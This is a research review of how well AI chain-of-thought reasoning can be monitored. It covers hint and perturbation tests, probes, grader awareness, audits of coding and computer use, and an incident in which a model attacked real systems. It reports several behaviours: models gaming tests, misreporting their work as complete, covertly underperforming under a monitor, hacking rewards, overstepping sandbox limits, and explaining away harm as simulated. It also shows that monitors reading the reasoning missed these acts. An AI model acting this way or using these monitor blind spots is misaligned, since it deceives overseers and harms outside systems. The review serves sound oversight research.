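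Tighter limits cause a different problem. Given a limit of 20 characters, the same model reasoned that the number must be a mistake, changed the limit in the test file to 2,000 and wrote an ordinary solution. People could reasonably disagree about whether this is cheating. If only edits without a good excuse count as cheating, the monitor's score on the length-limited tasks rises by about 17 percentage points.

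Researchers can test models on advice even though it has no correct answer to compare with. In the test based on Reddit stories, Xiong and colleagues ignored the community's verdict and recorded only whether the model agreed with the opinion in the prompt. They can be sure that the model agreed, but they have to estimate how often the prompt caused the agreement.

Ivanova and colleagues reduce uncertainty by resampling. In their stopping task, they continued each partial chain of thought 50 times and kept it only if at least 45 continuations gave the same result. They also balanced the lengths of the examples, because a monitor could otherwise score well just by predicting that long chains would soon end. These precautions make the labels more reliable but also remove ambiguous cases, which may be more common in some domains than in others.

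### Hidden and visible reasoning

Comparisons between domains can also mix two kinds of text. Some developers hide the section in which a model thinks before it replies, and researchers who can't see it sometimes ask the model to reason in its visible reply instead. *The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output* compared the two in six models and found consistent differences in features such as self-talk, checking and backtracking. In some models, one or two of these features were enough to identify the kind of text more than 90% of the time. The differences were larger on harder datasets, so using visible reasoning could distort results more in a hard domain than in an easy one.

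Where the models reasoned also affected how well they could conceal misbehaviour. When Claude Sonnet 4 knew a monitor was reading, it managed to underperform covertly 47% of the time if it reasoned in the visible reply and 8% if it reasoned in the thinking section. A study of reasoning in the visible reply could therefore make monitoring look less reliable in a domain than it would be with access to the thinking section.

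Ordinary replies also leave out much of the deliberation. According to *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026), steps that evaluate earlier work make up 18.8% of thinking sections but 5.4% of final answers. In *Lie to Me*, a keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of thinking sections and 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young describes this gap as suppression, but a short answer may leave out the hint because it leaves out nearly all of the reasoning.

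### Gaps that remain when the format is fixed

Differences between tests can't explain all the variation between types of task. Jia and Mu found large differences between subjects within MMLU, where the format was always the same. Xiong and colleagues also used the same format and types of hint for code, science and general knowledge, yet the DeepSeek model trained on medium-difficulty mathematics scored 0.17 higher on code than on science.

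The judge might still account for some of that gap, since Xiong and colleagues' two monitors agreed least on code. But the gap shrank to 0.06 on the same test when the model was trained with the higher limit on response length. The original gap may therefore have been real but due more to how this model was trained than to anything about code.

Two other papers found differences between tasks that need knowledge and tasks that need reasoning. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) reports systematic differences across four datasets in a single benchmark. *The Reliance Hypothesis* tested whether models rely more on written reasoning in languages for which they have less training data. On knowledge tasks, three of the four models did, with correlations from −0.36 to −0.51. On reasoning tasks, only one of those three showed a clear effect, at −0.31. The choice of metric is unlikely to explain this difference,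 because the three metrics largely agreed. Different tests can exaggerate or hide a gap between domains, but some of the variation comes from how models handle the tasks.

### What a fair comparison would hold constant

To compare domains fairly, researchers would use the same model version, hint and answer format in each, read the same section of the model's output, and match the problems by how difficult they are for that model. Since a hint may influence a model more in one subject than in another, they should also compare domains at similar levels of influence. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) compares kinds of model in a similar way, using a range of rates at which they rely on hints.

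The monitor, its instructions and its cut-off should also stay the same. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses one monitor for all tasks and models. It also samples 30 responses with each intervention and 30 without, and uses separate responses to select questions and to score them. Using the same responses for both would favour questions on which chance had exaggerated the hint's effect. The risk is greater with small samples, such as the four hinted responses per question that Xiong and colleagues used.

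Using the same monitor for every task does not make the comparison fair if the monitor is more accurate on mathematics than on code. Researchers would need to check it against human labels in each domain and report its errors for each one. Young recommends using at least two judges and publishing the range of results. Using more than one kind of test would also help. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) ran six monitorability tests on 12 models and found that the relationship between monitorability and controllability depended on the test.

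Researchers could also measure the effect of the format directly by giving a model the same problems in multiple-choice and free-form versions, with the same hint pointing to the same wrong answer in both.

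## Whether harder problems make reasoning more or less revealing

Researchers who compare domains try to match the problems by difficulty, but the evidence conflicts on how difficulty affects transparency. In perturbation tests, such as Jia and Mu's, which planted errors in the reasoning, answers depend more on the written reasoning when problems are harder for the model. In hint tests, models disclose their use of hints less often on harder problems. The perturbation results suggest that a monitor should trust a chain of thought most on hard problems, while the hint results suggest the opposite.

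### Less disclosure on harder questions

In an early hint test, reported in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions from MMLU and the harder GPQA. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Both models acknowledged hints less often on GPQA than on MMLU. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the models were not omitting it to be brief.

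The overall rates depend heavily on the set-up. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, using more explicit hints and possibly a newer version of the model. The gap between the two benchmarks is more informative because Chen, Benton and colleagues used the same hints for both.

Xiong and colleagues found a similar pattern in their two small models. They tested the models on 200 puzzles in each of three sizes from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles in which the solver combines clues to work out who has what. Monitorability, measured by g-mean², fell as the puzzles grew. It was also lower on GPQA than on MMLU's college biology, chemistry and physics questions. The ZebraLogic comparison isolates difficulty better because the type of puzzle stays the same.

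One hypothesis is that a model can solve an easier problem in its chain of thought, so its answer follows from the text, while on a problem it can't solve, it may use a hint without saying so.

Their scoring method could also produce part of the decline. It is meant to exclude questions on which the hint has no effect, but some are included by chance. Suppose a model is guessing among four options and the hint has no effect, so it picks the hinted option a quarter of the time with or without the hint. In four runs with the hint and four without, it will still pick that option more often in the hinted runs about a third of the time. The question is then scored as if the hint had an effect, and the model gets a low score for not mentioning an influence that didn't exist. On an easy question, where the model picks that wrong option in only 1% of runs, this happens about 4% of the time. Even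 a completely candid model could therefore score lower on harder questions. The published results don't show how much of the decline this explains.

### Harder questions and harder hints

Either the question or the hint can be harder, and the two seem to have opposite effects on disclosure. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* tested Gemini models on GPQA questions with two kinds of hint. The simple hint stated a wrong answer in the question's metadata. The complex hint gave a calculation that led to the wrong answer, such as turning letters into numbers, adding them and taking the remainder after division by 4. The models often followed the simple hint without mentioning it. They rarely followed the complex hint, and often showed the calculation when they did.

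Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, repeated this on 11 models. They measured how often a model followed a hint without acknowledging it, and subtracted how often it chose the same answer with no hint. For GPT-5.5, the difference was 38 percentage points with simple hints and 5 with complex ones. For gpt-oss-120b, it was only 3 points even with simple hints. Models may follow complex hints less often because they can't work them out or because they reconsider while writing, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

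Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025), in *Unspoken Hints*, found the same effect of complexity on problems without answer options. They gave Gemini 2 Flash correct hints on AIME competition problems. The model never acknowledged the hint when a professor stated the answer directly, but acknowledged it in 78% of responses when the professor gave it as an expression with two arithmetic operations. For GPT-4o, the rate rose only from 4% to 14%.

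These studies also bear on whether models hide their use of hints because they can't solve the problem themselves. GPT-4o solved 17.5% of the AIME problems unaided and 47.9% when the professor stated the correct answer. The hint added about 30 points, but only 4.2% of responses acknowledged it, so at most about one in seven of the additional correct answers could have included an acknowledgement. This looks like the behaviour that Xiong and colleagues describe. But Gemini 2 Flash, which solved 68.5% unaided, rose to 94.4% and never acknowledged the hint, so a model doesn't have to be weak at a task to use a hint without saying so.

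Correct hints may be a special case. Young cites a study in which Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A helpful hint agrees with correct reasoning, so the model has no conflict to comment on.

Dhoot and colleagues used wrong hints, and only on questions that a model had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts. A complete inability to answer the questions therefore can't explain why GPT-5.5 used simple hints without disclosing them. When Dhoot and colleagues dropped this restriction for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model followed complex hints about twice as often, as we would expect if models rely on hints when they are stuck, but it followed simple hints no more often. They report this comparison for only one model, and it covers how often the model followed hints, not how often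 it disclosed them.

### When the answer settles

Researchers can also use probes to compare when a model settles on an answer with when its text reveals it. Boppana and colleagues found that their probes often identified the answer before a monitor could. They also measured the difference between the rates at which the probes and the monitor became more accurate as the model wrote. The difference is near 0 when the answer develops in the activations and the text together, and large when the monitor is catching up with an answer the model already had.

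The difference between the reasoning text and the model's internal state was smaller on harder questions for both models. For DeepSeek-R1, it fell from 0.417 on MMLU to 0.012 on the harder GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it fell much less, from 0.435 to 0.227.

In 215 of 522 MMLU responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence in the final answer stayed at or above 90% throughout. One of these responses was to a question about the meaning of "New World Order". The model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, with no change in the probe's confidence. On another MMLU question, about Python, the model corrected its answer partway through to account for the question specifying Python 3, and the probe's prediction changed at around the same point. A benchmark's average can therefore hide the difference between responses in which the probe's prediction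 changes with the written reasoning and responses in which it doesn't.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that the choice of model mattered more than difficulty. They cut off each chain of thought after every sentence, made the model answer, and looked for the sentence that raised its confidence most. In tests on mathematics, logic and science, one Gemma model reached this point after 13% to 23% of the text, depending on the benchmark, whereas gpt-oss-20b reached it after 43% to 68%.

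This doesn't contradict the results from MMLU, because Scalena and colleagues excluded the easiest questions, those a model could answer correctly without reasoning. Difficulty may determine whether a model reaches its answer while writing out its reasoning, while the model's habits determine how long it keeps writing afterwards.

They also altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME problems. When they changed a fifth of the numbers in the text before the model settled on an answer, and removed the later text, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs. When they changed a fifth of the numbers after that point and kept the rest of the text, it stayed the same in 95%. This may help explain why planted errors have more effect on harder problems. If a model settles on an answer later, an error halfway through is more likely to come before it has settled.

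Some answers form before the model writes any reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* reports that simple probes could read the final answer from activations before the reasoning began, and that pushing the activations along the probes' direction could change the answer. When the researchers steered a model towards a wrong answer, the model sometimes invented facts to support that answer or drew a conclusion that didn't follow. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) also found that such signals affect the answer. On one logic benchmark, removing them changed whether a 32-billion-parameter model was correct in 55% of cases.

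The same can happen with actions. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could sometimes predict whether a model would use a tool before it wrote any reasoning. Steering reversed 7% to 79% of these decisions, depending on the model and benchmark, and the chain of thought often justified the new choice. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes models that settle on an answer early, even without a hint in the prompt, and then write reasoning that is often sound but doesn't affect the answer.

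*Why2Speak* (2026) provides a counterexample. Three quarters of the way through the reasoning, its probes predicted a model's decision little better than the text alone did, and they became highly accurate only at the end. But a probe used at the end may be detecting what the model has just written, so this result doesn't show when the model decided.

Overall, the comparisons between easy and hard questions support the perturbation results. But they provide little evidence about disclosure, because a probe that detects answer C doesn't show whether the model worked out C or took it from a professor's note.

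### One model, three problems

The results of both tests could be right if difficulty has more than two levels, such as an easy sum, a hard puzzle the model can solve, and a question beyond its ability.

The model can add 36 and 59 without writing out the steps, so it still answers 95 if a researcher alters its written working. It also answers 95 if the prompt says that a professor favours 85, so the hint test discards the question. The written working has little effect on the answer, but there is also no hidden influence on it.

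In the puzzle, the model starts with 17 and, eight times in a row, must multiply by 3, add 4 and keep the last two digits. The correct working is 55, 69, 11, 37, 15, 49, 51, 57. Suppose the model can't reach 57 without writing these numbers down. If a researcher changes the 11 to 21 and the model continues from there, it gets 87, so its answer depends heavily on the written working. If the prompt instead includes a hint that a professor favours 75, the model's own working contradicts the hint. Whether the model keeps 57 or switches to 75, it has a reason to mention the disagreement.

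The last question is which of four compounds a chemical reaction produces, and the model lacks the chemistry knowledge to work it out. The hint is that a professor favours C. The model writes a plausible argument for C and never mentions the professor. It has no answer of its own that conflicts with the hint, so nothing prompts it to mention the hint. If a researcher then changes a step so that the argument supports B, the model may switch to B. The perturbation test would show that the answer depends on the text, and the hint test would show that the text omits the source of the answer. Both results would be correct, because the hint influenced the answer through the argument. Bürger and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which a patient's sex influenced diagnoses through reasoning that did not mention it.

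### Whether this reconciles the findings

This account would be circular if "beyond the model's ability" just meant the questions on which models hide hints. Researchers can avoid this by measuring the model's accuracy both when it can write out its reasoning and when it must answer immediately. Both accuracies are high for the sum, only the first is high for the puzzle, and both are low for the chemistry question. Most of the studies use a single accuracy figure or the name of a benchmark, which can't distinguish the puzzle from the chemistry question.

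Under these definitions, a question beyond a weak model may be solvable for a strong one, so if the account is right, stronger models should disclose more hints on the same questions. Young's results for 12 models allow a rough check. According to Claude Sonnet 4, the six models that were most accurate without hints acknowledged an average of 78% of the hints that changed their answers, and the other six acknowledged 60%. According to the word search and panel, the averages were 96% and 66%.

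The opposite trend appears in how early models reveal their answers. Boppana and colleagues found that smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 had a smaller gap between probe and monitor on MMLU, especially in the first half of the reasoning. The tests therefore still seem to conflict when the models change but the questions don't, so the conflict is less likely to be a quirk of GPQA. However, the models differ in training as well as ability, and OLMo-3.1-32B acknowledged 81% of hints despite being among Young's less accurate models.

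The account also predicts that writing out its reasoning should help a model resist a wrong hint on problems it can solve that way. Dhoot and colleagues tested four training stages of OLMo-3 on questions that all four could answer at least half the time. When the final version had to answer immediately, the hint made it 19 percentage points more likely to choose the hinted answer. When it could reason first, the increase was 7 points. Writing also helped at two of the other three stages. It didn't help at the remaining one, where the model tended to construct a justification for the hinted answer. The account further predicts that writing should help much less on questions the model can't solve, but this experiment did not include such questions.

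This account has two serious problems. First, models also fail to disclose simple hints on questions they can solve, as GPT-5.5 did, so inability can be at most one cause of non-disclosure. Second, the account assumes that the written reasoning still shapes the answer when a model follows a hint it can't check. The model could instead take C directly from the professor's hint and then write an argument that has no effect on the answer. The chemistry question would then resemble the sum, with the answer fixed before the reasoning was written, except that the answer would come from the hint.

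Existing perturbation tests can't settle this. Jia and Mu began only with correct answers, which excludes questions beyond the model's ability except those it guessed correctly. Xiong and colleagues came closer by running a hint test and a draft-to-answer test on the same models. But they didn't run the second test on ZebraLogic or MMLU science, so their results can't show how much the models relied on the text as disclosure fell. The account explains how the two sets of findings could be consistent, but its claim about the hardest questions is still largely a guess.

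### An experiment that would decide

Researchers could run both tests on one model with a single type of puzzle, such as the repeated calculation above, varying only the number of steps. They would first measure the model's accuracy at each length with and without written reasoning. Dhoot and colleagues' elimination puzzles already provide a partial scale of this kind. OLMo3-32B's accuracy without written reasoning fell from 83% to 28% to 4% as they added constraints, while models that could write out their reasoning solved nearly all the puzzles. The new set would need to include puzzles long enough that the model failed even with written reasoning.

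At each length, the researchers would plant errors in ordinary chains of thought and, separately, add a simple hint pointing to a wrong answer. They would also plant errors in the chains of thought that followed the hint, to see whether the text still affected the answer. They could use probes to check whether the model had adopted the hinted answer before it began writing.

Each puzzle would need many runs, with one set for choosing the puzzles and another for scoring them. Zaman and Srivastava show why one chain of thought per question isn't enough. They gave models a professor's hint and measured whether a model ever mentioned it in up to 16 samples. With all 16, the score reached nearly 0.9 for a small Gemma model but stayed below 0.5 for two other models. Repeated runs would distinguish a model that never mentions the hint on hard puzzles from one that mentions it only occasionally.

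If the three-part account is right, disclosure should stay fairly steady while the model can solve the puzzles in writing, and fall when it no longer can. Planted errors should still change its answers after that point. A steady fall in disclosure across puzzles the model can solve would count against the account. If that fall disappeared with more runs, the scoring would be the likely cause. If planted errors stopped changing the model's answers once it began to follow hints it couldn't check, its reliance on the text would be greatest at medium difficulty.

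## Whether findings from exam questions carry over to coding and computer use

Most of the evidence on difficulty comes from puzzles and exam questions, where a model writes one chain of thought and then gives one answer. A model that repairs a program or fills in forms on a website reasons in pieces between actions, so the text that led to a result may be spread over hundreds of steps. Hint tests and perturbation tests depend on a researcher being able to find that text.

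### Reasoning spread over steps, files and tools

Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during security exercises. The runs each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. In Claude Mythos 5's run of 1,881 actions, the model settled on its plan between actions 60 and 69 and carried it out around action 1,400. A monitor that read only the reasoning just before the harmful act would have missed the text where the model decided on it.

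When a model has tools, some of its working may be outside the chain of thought. For example, a model with access to a computer could solve the puzzle that turns 17 into 57 through eight rounds of arithmetic by writing a short program and reading the output. Its chain of thought might mention only that it will run a loop, so planting an error there would probably not change the answer. On an exam question, we would take that as a sign that the model had worked out the answer silently, but here the working is in the program, where we can read it. Low causal reliance on the chain of thought is therefore weaker evidence of hidden reasoning when a model has tools.

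A model can also use files to recover from a planted error. If it has saved its intermediate results and a researcher changes one in the chain of thought, the model may reread the file and continue with the correct one. A fair perturbation test would have to change every copy of the result.

Hint tests are also harder with agents (models that act through tools). An exam question has one prompt, and the researcher knows where the hint is, but an agent receives new text with every tool result, and any of it may influence the next action. Jia and colleagues' completeness condition requires the chain of thought to account for the prompt's influence on the answer. For an agent, the chain of thought would have to account for the influence of everything the agent had read so far.

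A model can also process only a limited amount of text at once. When a session exceeds the limit, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary, a step developers call compaction. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Almost none of its answers acknowledged this shortly before the second compaction, but about 40% did shortly after. What the model says about its situation in one part of a session may therefore not reliably indicate what it would say in the next.

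When an agent takes actions, researchers can check what it writes against the commands, edited files and test results it leaves behind. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of them. In one session, an agent had to convert a set of tests to a new format. It acknowledged in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, but its final report said the tests had been converted. The edited file showed that the reasoning was accurate and the report was misleading.

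The second record is useful only if someone looks at it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a tentative test of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in which an automated grader marked some solutions as cheating. The model described these solutions so convincingly that the grader seemed to be wrong. On closer inspection, the numbers in the model's descriptions differed slightly from those in its code, and the difference affected what the code did.

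Developers can automate this comparison. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model with two sets of safeguards, reports how often a classifier found that a model's final account of its work contradicted what it had done. On the same set of training tasks, the rate was 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. The true rates are probably higher, because the classifier flags only clear-cut cases.

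All of these checks help establish what the model did, but they are much less useful for determining why. A deleted test looks the same in the file whether the model thought the test was obsolete or wanted to hide a failure, so a monitor still depends on the chain of thought to tell which.

### Plans for short programs

Short programming problems fall between exam questions and agent work, because the model writes its reasoning once but produces code that can be run. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (Xue, Uddin and Wang, 2025) examines the reasoning of six models on 100 practical Python tasks. Twenty-one graduate students, three per task, judged whether each step was useful, whether it followed from the steps before, and whether the reasoning covered every requirement. Incomplete coverage was the most common problem, at 44.5%, mainly because the reasoning overlooked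 unusual inputs such as an empty file.

These ratings measure the quality of the reasoning, not its faithfulness. If a plan omits the case of empty files and the program does too, the plan may still describe the program accurately. The researchers also told every model to set out its reasoning in labelled steps, and the models averaged about six per task. Even DeepSeek-R1, which produces a separate record of its raw reasoning, got this instruction. The students therefore rated a tidied-up account, which may differ from what the models write without that instruction.

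One experiment comes closer to testing causal reliance. Xue and colleagues took tasks that a model had solved and had it try again with fewer steps. On ordinary tasks, the models could often lose 10% to 30% of their steps and still succeed. On hard tasks, most failed after just a 10% cut. In one example, cutting seven steps to four removed the ones that read the input file and wrote the output, and the solution failed.

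This matches the perturbation results from exam questions, but there were only 14 hard tasks, and each model had solved between two and five of them. A model that solves a hard problem once may fail on a second attempt by chance, so the missing steps may not have caused all of the failures.

### Reasoning about the grader

In longer coding sessions, models also reason about how someone will grade their work. Anthropic calls this grader awareness and tracked it while training Mythos 5.1. Claude Opus 4.8 read each transcript and answered yes or no to whether it showed grader awareness. It counted only cases where the prompt had not mentioned how the work would be graded, because a model discussing a grader it had been told about would be unsurprising.

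Mythos 5.1 showed grader awareness in most long agentic coding episodes at the start of reinforcement learning. At the end of training, the rate was about 5% in the environments that train alignment, helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

Transcript length could explain part of this gap. The verdict applies to a whole transcript, and a single remark may be enough to trigger it. Anthropic's published example, a mathematics problem, contains only two references to a grader. If a model had a 2% chance of mentioning the grader in every thousand words, whatever the task, it would do so at least once in about 10% of 5,000-word transcripts and 64% of 50,000-word transcripts. The longer task would seem to produce far more grader awareness, even though the model's habits were the same.

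A change in the typical length of training episodes could look like a change in the model's tendency to consider graders. To avoid this, Anthropic divided the episodes that build capabilities into four groups, separating agentic coding from everything else and then splitting each category at its median length. Within each group, the rate stayed fairly constant throughout training.

The comparison with alignment environments is less well controlled, because Anthropic gives the 5% as a single figure for episodes of all lengths. That rate was lower than the rate in three of the four groups, but in the fourth the model mentioned graders about as rarely as in alignment training, or less. Grader awareness therefore wasn't consistently higher in capability training than in alignment training.

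The behaviour is not unique to Mythos 5.1 either. Anthropic compared the model with Claude Opus 5 on the same tasks from 16 coding environments and found similar rates. It had chosen those environments because grader awareness was high in them, so the results can be used to compare the two models but not to estimate how common the behaviour is in coding generally.

#### Candour or a habit of working for the grader

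A high measured rate could be a good or bad sign for a monitor, because it is the share of episodes in which the model considers the grader, multiplied by the share of those in which it writes this down. Suppose the model thought about graders in 60% of episodes in both coding and alignment training, but mentioned them every time in coding and one time in twelve in alignment. The measured rates would be 60% and 5%, and the coding transcripts would be a much more reliable record of its thoughts about graders. If the model instead always wrote such thoughts down, the same rates would mean that the transcripts were equally reliable and that it thought about graders more often in coding.

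Both explanations can also be true at once. During the training of the earlier Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic used a classifier to find episodes in which the model recognised a constraint and then argued its way around it. The classifier flagged between 1.7% and 3.4% of episodes, depending on the stage of training. In 42.1% of the flagged episodes, the model argued that the tests would not check. In another 15.5%, it tried to guess the answer key. In one such case, the model concluded that the correct answer was 7 but gave 6 because it thought the key probably had 6. Its chain of thought was very revealing, and showed that the model was trying to satisfy the grader.

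Anthropic believes that in most of the cases it flagged for grader awareness, thinking about the grader did not lead to cheating. A separate check of a large family of coding environments found that Mythos 5.1 cheated and was rewarded for it in about 0.06% of episodes. It tried to find answers or hidden tests outside the task's own materials much more often, in roughly 20% of episodes in the environments it shared with other recent models. The low rate of rewarded cheating may therefore be due as much to well-protected tests as to the model's restraint.

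To separate candour from habit, researchers would need to measure the thoughts that a model doesn't write down. Anthropic does something similar for test awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company used interpretability tools and found that this recognition shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. These figures can't be compared with the grader-awareness rates, because they concern a different thought and come from simulated audits instead of training. Applying the same tools to coding and alignment episodes of similar length would show whether the model was thinking about graders without writing it down in one of them.

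The unwritten part matters because such beliefs can change what a model does. In peralice's test, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%.

### The computer-use audit

Computer use through a graphical interface is harder to judge than coding. The model works on a simulated computer with a browser, files and applications, and it can reach a result that looks right in many ways. Anthropic reports that the models it uses to classify behaviour in these environments often could not determine whether an action counted as reward hacking, or earning the reward in a way the designers did not intend.

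In a small fraction of the training mix, the tasks were faulty because the model faced a login screen without having been given a password. It could earn the reward only by getting past the screen, so training encouraged it to guess. Anthropic then built a test from environments that had not shown this fault. Every model it tried, including Mythos 5.1, guessed at login details in every run. In about 20% of runs, Mythos 5.1 also tampered with the system more seriously.

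Anthropic then audited every computer-use environment in the mix. About half either rewarded hacking or made it easy, and the company has set these aside until it can improve them. In a further test with new tasks, Mythos 5.1 hacked the reward about 15% of the time. Earlier checks missed the faults partly because Anthropic had tested the environments with weaker models that couldn't find the loopholes, and had not rechecked old environments after improving its methods.

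The audit provides evidence about how hard it is to judge behaviour in computer use, but it did not measure faithfulness, which is whether the model's chain of thought gives the real reasons for its actions. A model that guesses a password, for example, may write openly that it is guessing.

The audit still matters for measuring faithfulness, because a monitor's score is only meaningful if the labels are reliable. If classifiers can't reliably identify hacks, a low score in computer use might result from an unclear task, even if the model's reasoning was fully open.

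A hint test would avoid some of this, because it needs only a known cue and a measurable change in behaviour. Researchers could put a misleading note on a web page in half of the runs, count how often the note changed which button the model clicked, and check whether the reasoning before the click mentioned it. Security researchers already plant hostile instructions on screens to see whether models obey them, but these attacks succeeded in only 2 of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1, which would leave too few cases to score. An ordinary influence, such as a colleague's mistaken suggestion in an email, would probably work better.

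### What a reader would have made of the Mythos 5 incident

In the most serious of the four incidents, the gap between what the model wrote and what it did was much larger. Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company's systems as an exercise. It was told that the exercise had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the real internet open. The model published a malicious software package in PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that scan new packages. The model went on to enter a real company's live database.

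Throughout the run, the model described the setting as simulated in its chain of thought. It treated the results of its actions as part of a simulation in 72% of cases, did not address whether they were real in 27%, and clearly recognised them as signs of the real internet in only three cases, or about 1%. Anthropic then showed each result, without the rest of the transcript, to separate copies of the same model, which judged that 79% probably came from real systems. The model could therefore recognise the evidence but interpreted it differently during the task.

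The model once wrote that a web page "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step, it reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and would not be acceptable. It then decided it was fairly confident the internet was simulated, and carried on.

A person reading this would probably have concluded that the model had made an honest mistake. Anthropic did at first, reporting in July 2026 that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. It now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model said it believed.

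One of Anthropic's automated monitors made the same mistake when Anthropic ran it over the transcript. It flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning led it to treat the actions as having no real consequences. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

A typical hint test might not have caught the problem either. Such tests check for influences that the text leaves out, but here the model discussed the evidence and gave reasons to discount it. Young's judges disagreed about similar cases, in which a model mentioned the professor's opinion and then claimed to have reached the same answer independently.

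#### Did the stated belief drive the actions?

Anthropic tested this by editing the transcript just before the model committed to its plan, adding signs that the system was real, and running the model again from there. The share of runs in which the model's reasoning acknowledged that the system might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. The change in its stated view had no clear effect on its behaviour.

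The model did respond when a result stated outright that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. In these runs it never published the package by its original route, but in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

In another incident, involving an unreleased research model, the written reasoning had much more influence. The model broke into an outside system and later stopped when it recognised a real company's name. When Anthropic reran it from that moment, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. The researchers then wrote the opening of its next piece of reasoning. The model backed off in every run when the opening stated that the system was real, in 14% of runs when the opening was neutral, and in none when the opening stated that everything was simulated.

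This is close to a perturbation test on an agent, and it gives good evidence that the content of the chain of thought can determine an agent's actions. It doesn't contradict the Mythos 5 result, because in that test Anthropic changed the evidence and let the model write its own interpretation. A firm statement inserted into the reasoning is also stronger than the hedged remarks models usually write for themselves.

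Yudkowsky (2026) argues in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)* that the part of a model that talks to people does not control the part that writes code. This view comes from personal experience with the models and mainly concerns how they talk to users. If we extend it to the chain of thought, it fits Mythos 5 fairly well but not the research model.

The model's earlier actions also mattered. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40% when three of its own turns came after the reminder. Anthropic suspects that this momentum also affected how the model interpreted new evidence. Such an effect has little chance to build up in an exam question, which involves one short stretch of reasoning.

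It is unclear whether Mythos 5 believed the environment was simulated. In 44 of the 234 actions whose reasoning explicitly called it simulated, interpretability tools found an internal signal that it was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tools sometimes produce false findings. The chain of thought was faithful if the model held this badly reasoned belief, and unfaithful if it did not. Either way, it would have misled the monitor, so even a perfect faithfulness score would not have made this reasoning safe to rely on.

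#### A statement that had been true in training

The model's explanation may have been convincing partly because it was often correct elsewhere. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, mostly in a subset of computer-use tasks, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that the setting was simulated. In one episode, it wrote that paying for a ticket with a colleague's card might be financial misuse, but went ahead on the grounds that it was in a sandbox. These settings really were simulated, so a monitor checked only against such episodes would have found the model's statement accurate every time.

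Anthropic did not find a definite cause for the behaviour. The excuse became less common during Mythos 5's training, which counts against the idea that training was steadily rewarding it. The company thinks models may still tend to assume they are in a simulation when they are unsure, because so much of their training takes place in one.

The pattern persists in newer models, though less often. Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise with no legitimate solution, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right this time, so it is hard to know how they would behave in a real setting. But a monitor that looked only for statements about harming real people would have flagged nothing.

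The chain of thought can still help a monitor. In the research model's case, the monitor caught the incident only because the model's reasoning mentioned the harm. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged nothing, perhaps because the actions alone did not clearly show that anyone had been harmed. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and raising an alarm if either run flags something, would have caught both incidents, but would probably also produce more false alarms.

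## Whether reasoning reveals motives when there is no single right answer

When a model works on code, a monitor can compare its chain of thought with the files it changed. Advice, moral judgement and creative writing leave no such record. If a user asks whether it was wrong to miss a sister's wedding and the model says no, the monitor has only that reply to compare with the chain of thought. A reader would want to know whether the model based its reply on the facts or on what the user hoped to hear.

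### Why the reasoning might reveal less

There are three reasons to expect reasoning to be less transparent when a question has no single right answer. A model can often judge who is right in a family quarrel without intermediate steps, so its written reasoning may play no part in producing the answer. Models also get less training on such questions with rewards that a program can verify. And because a person or another model grades the reply, training may discourage reasoning that admits to flattery.

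The argument from training data is the weakest, because habits of reasoning carry over between subjects. The argument from need also has exceptions, since plotting a novel or weighing a long legal dispute can take many steps that depend on earlier ones.

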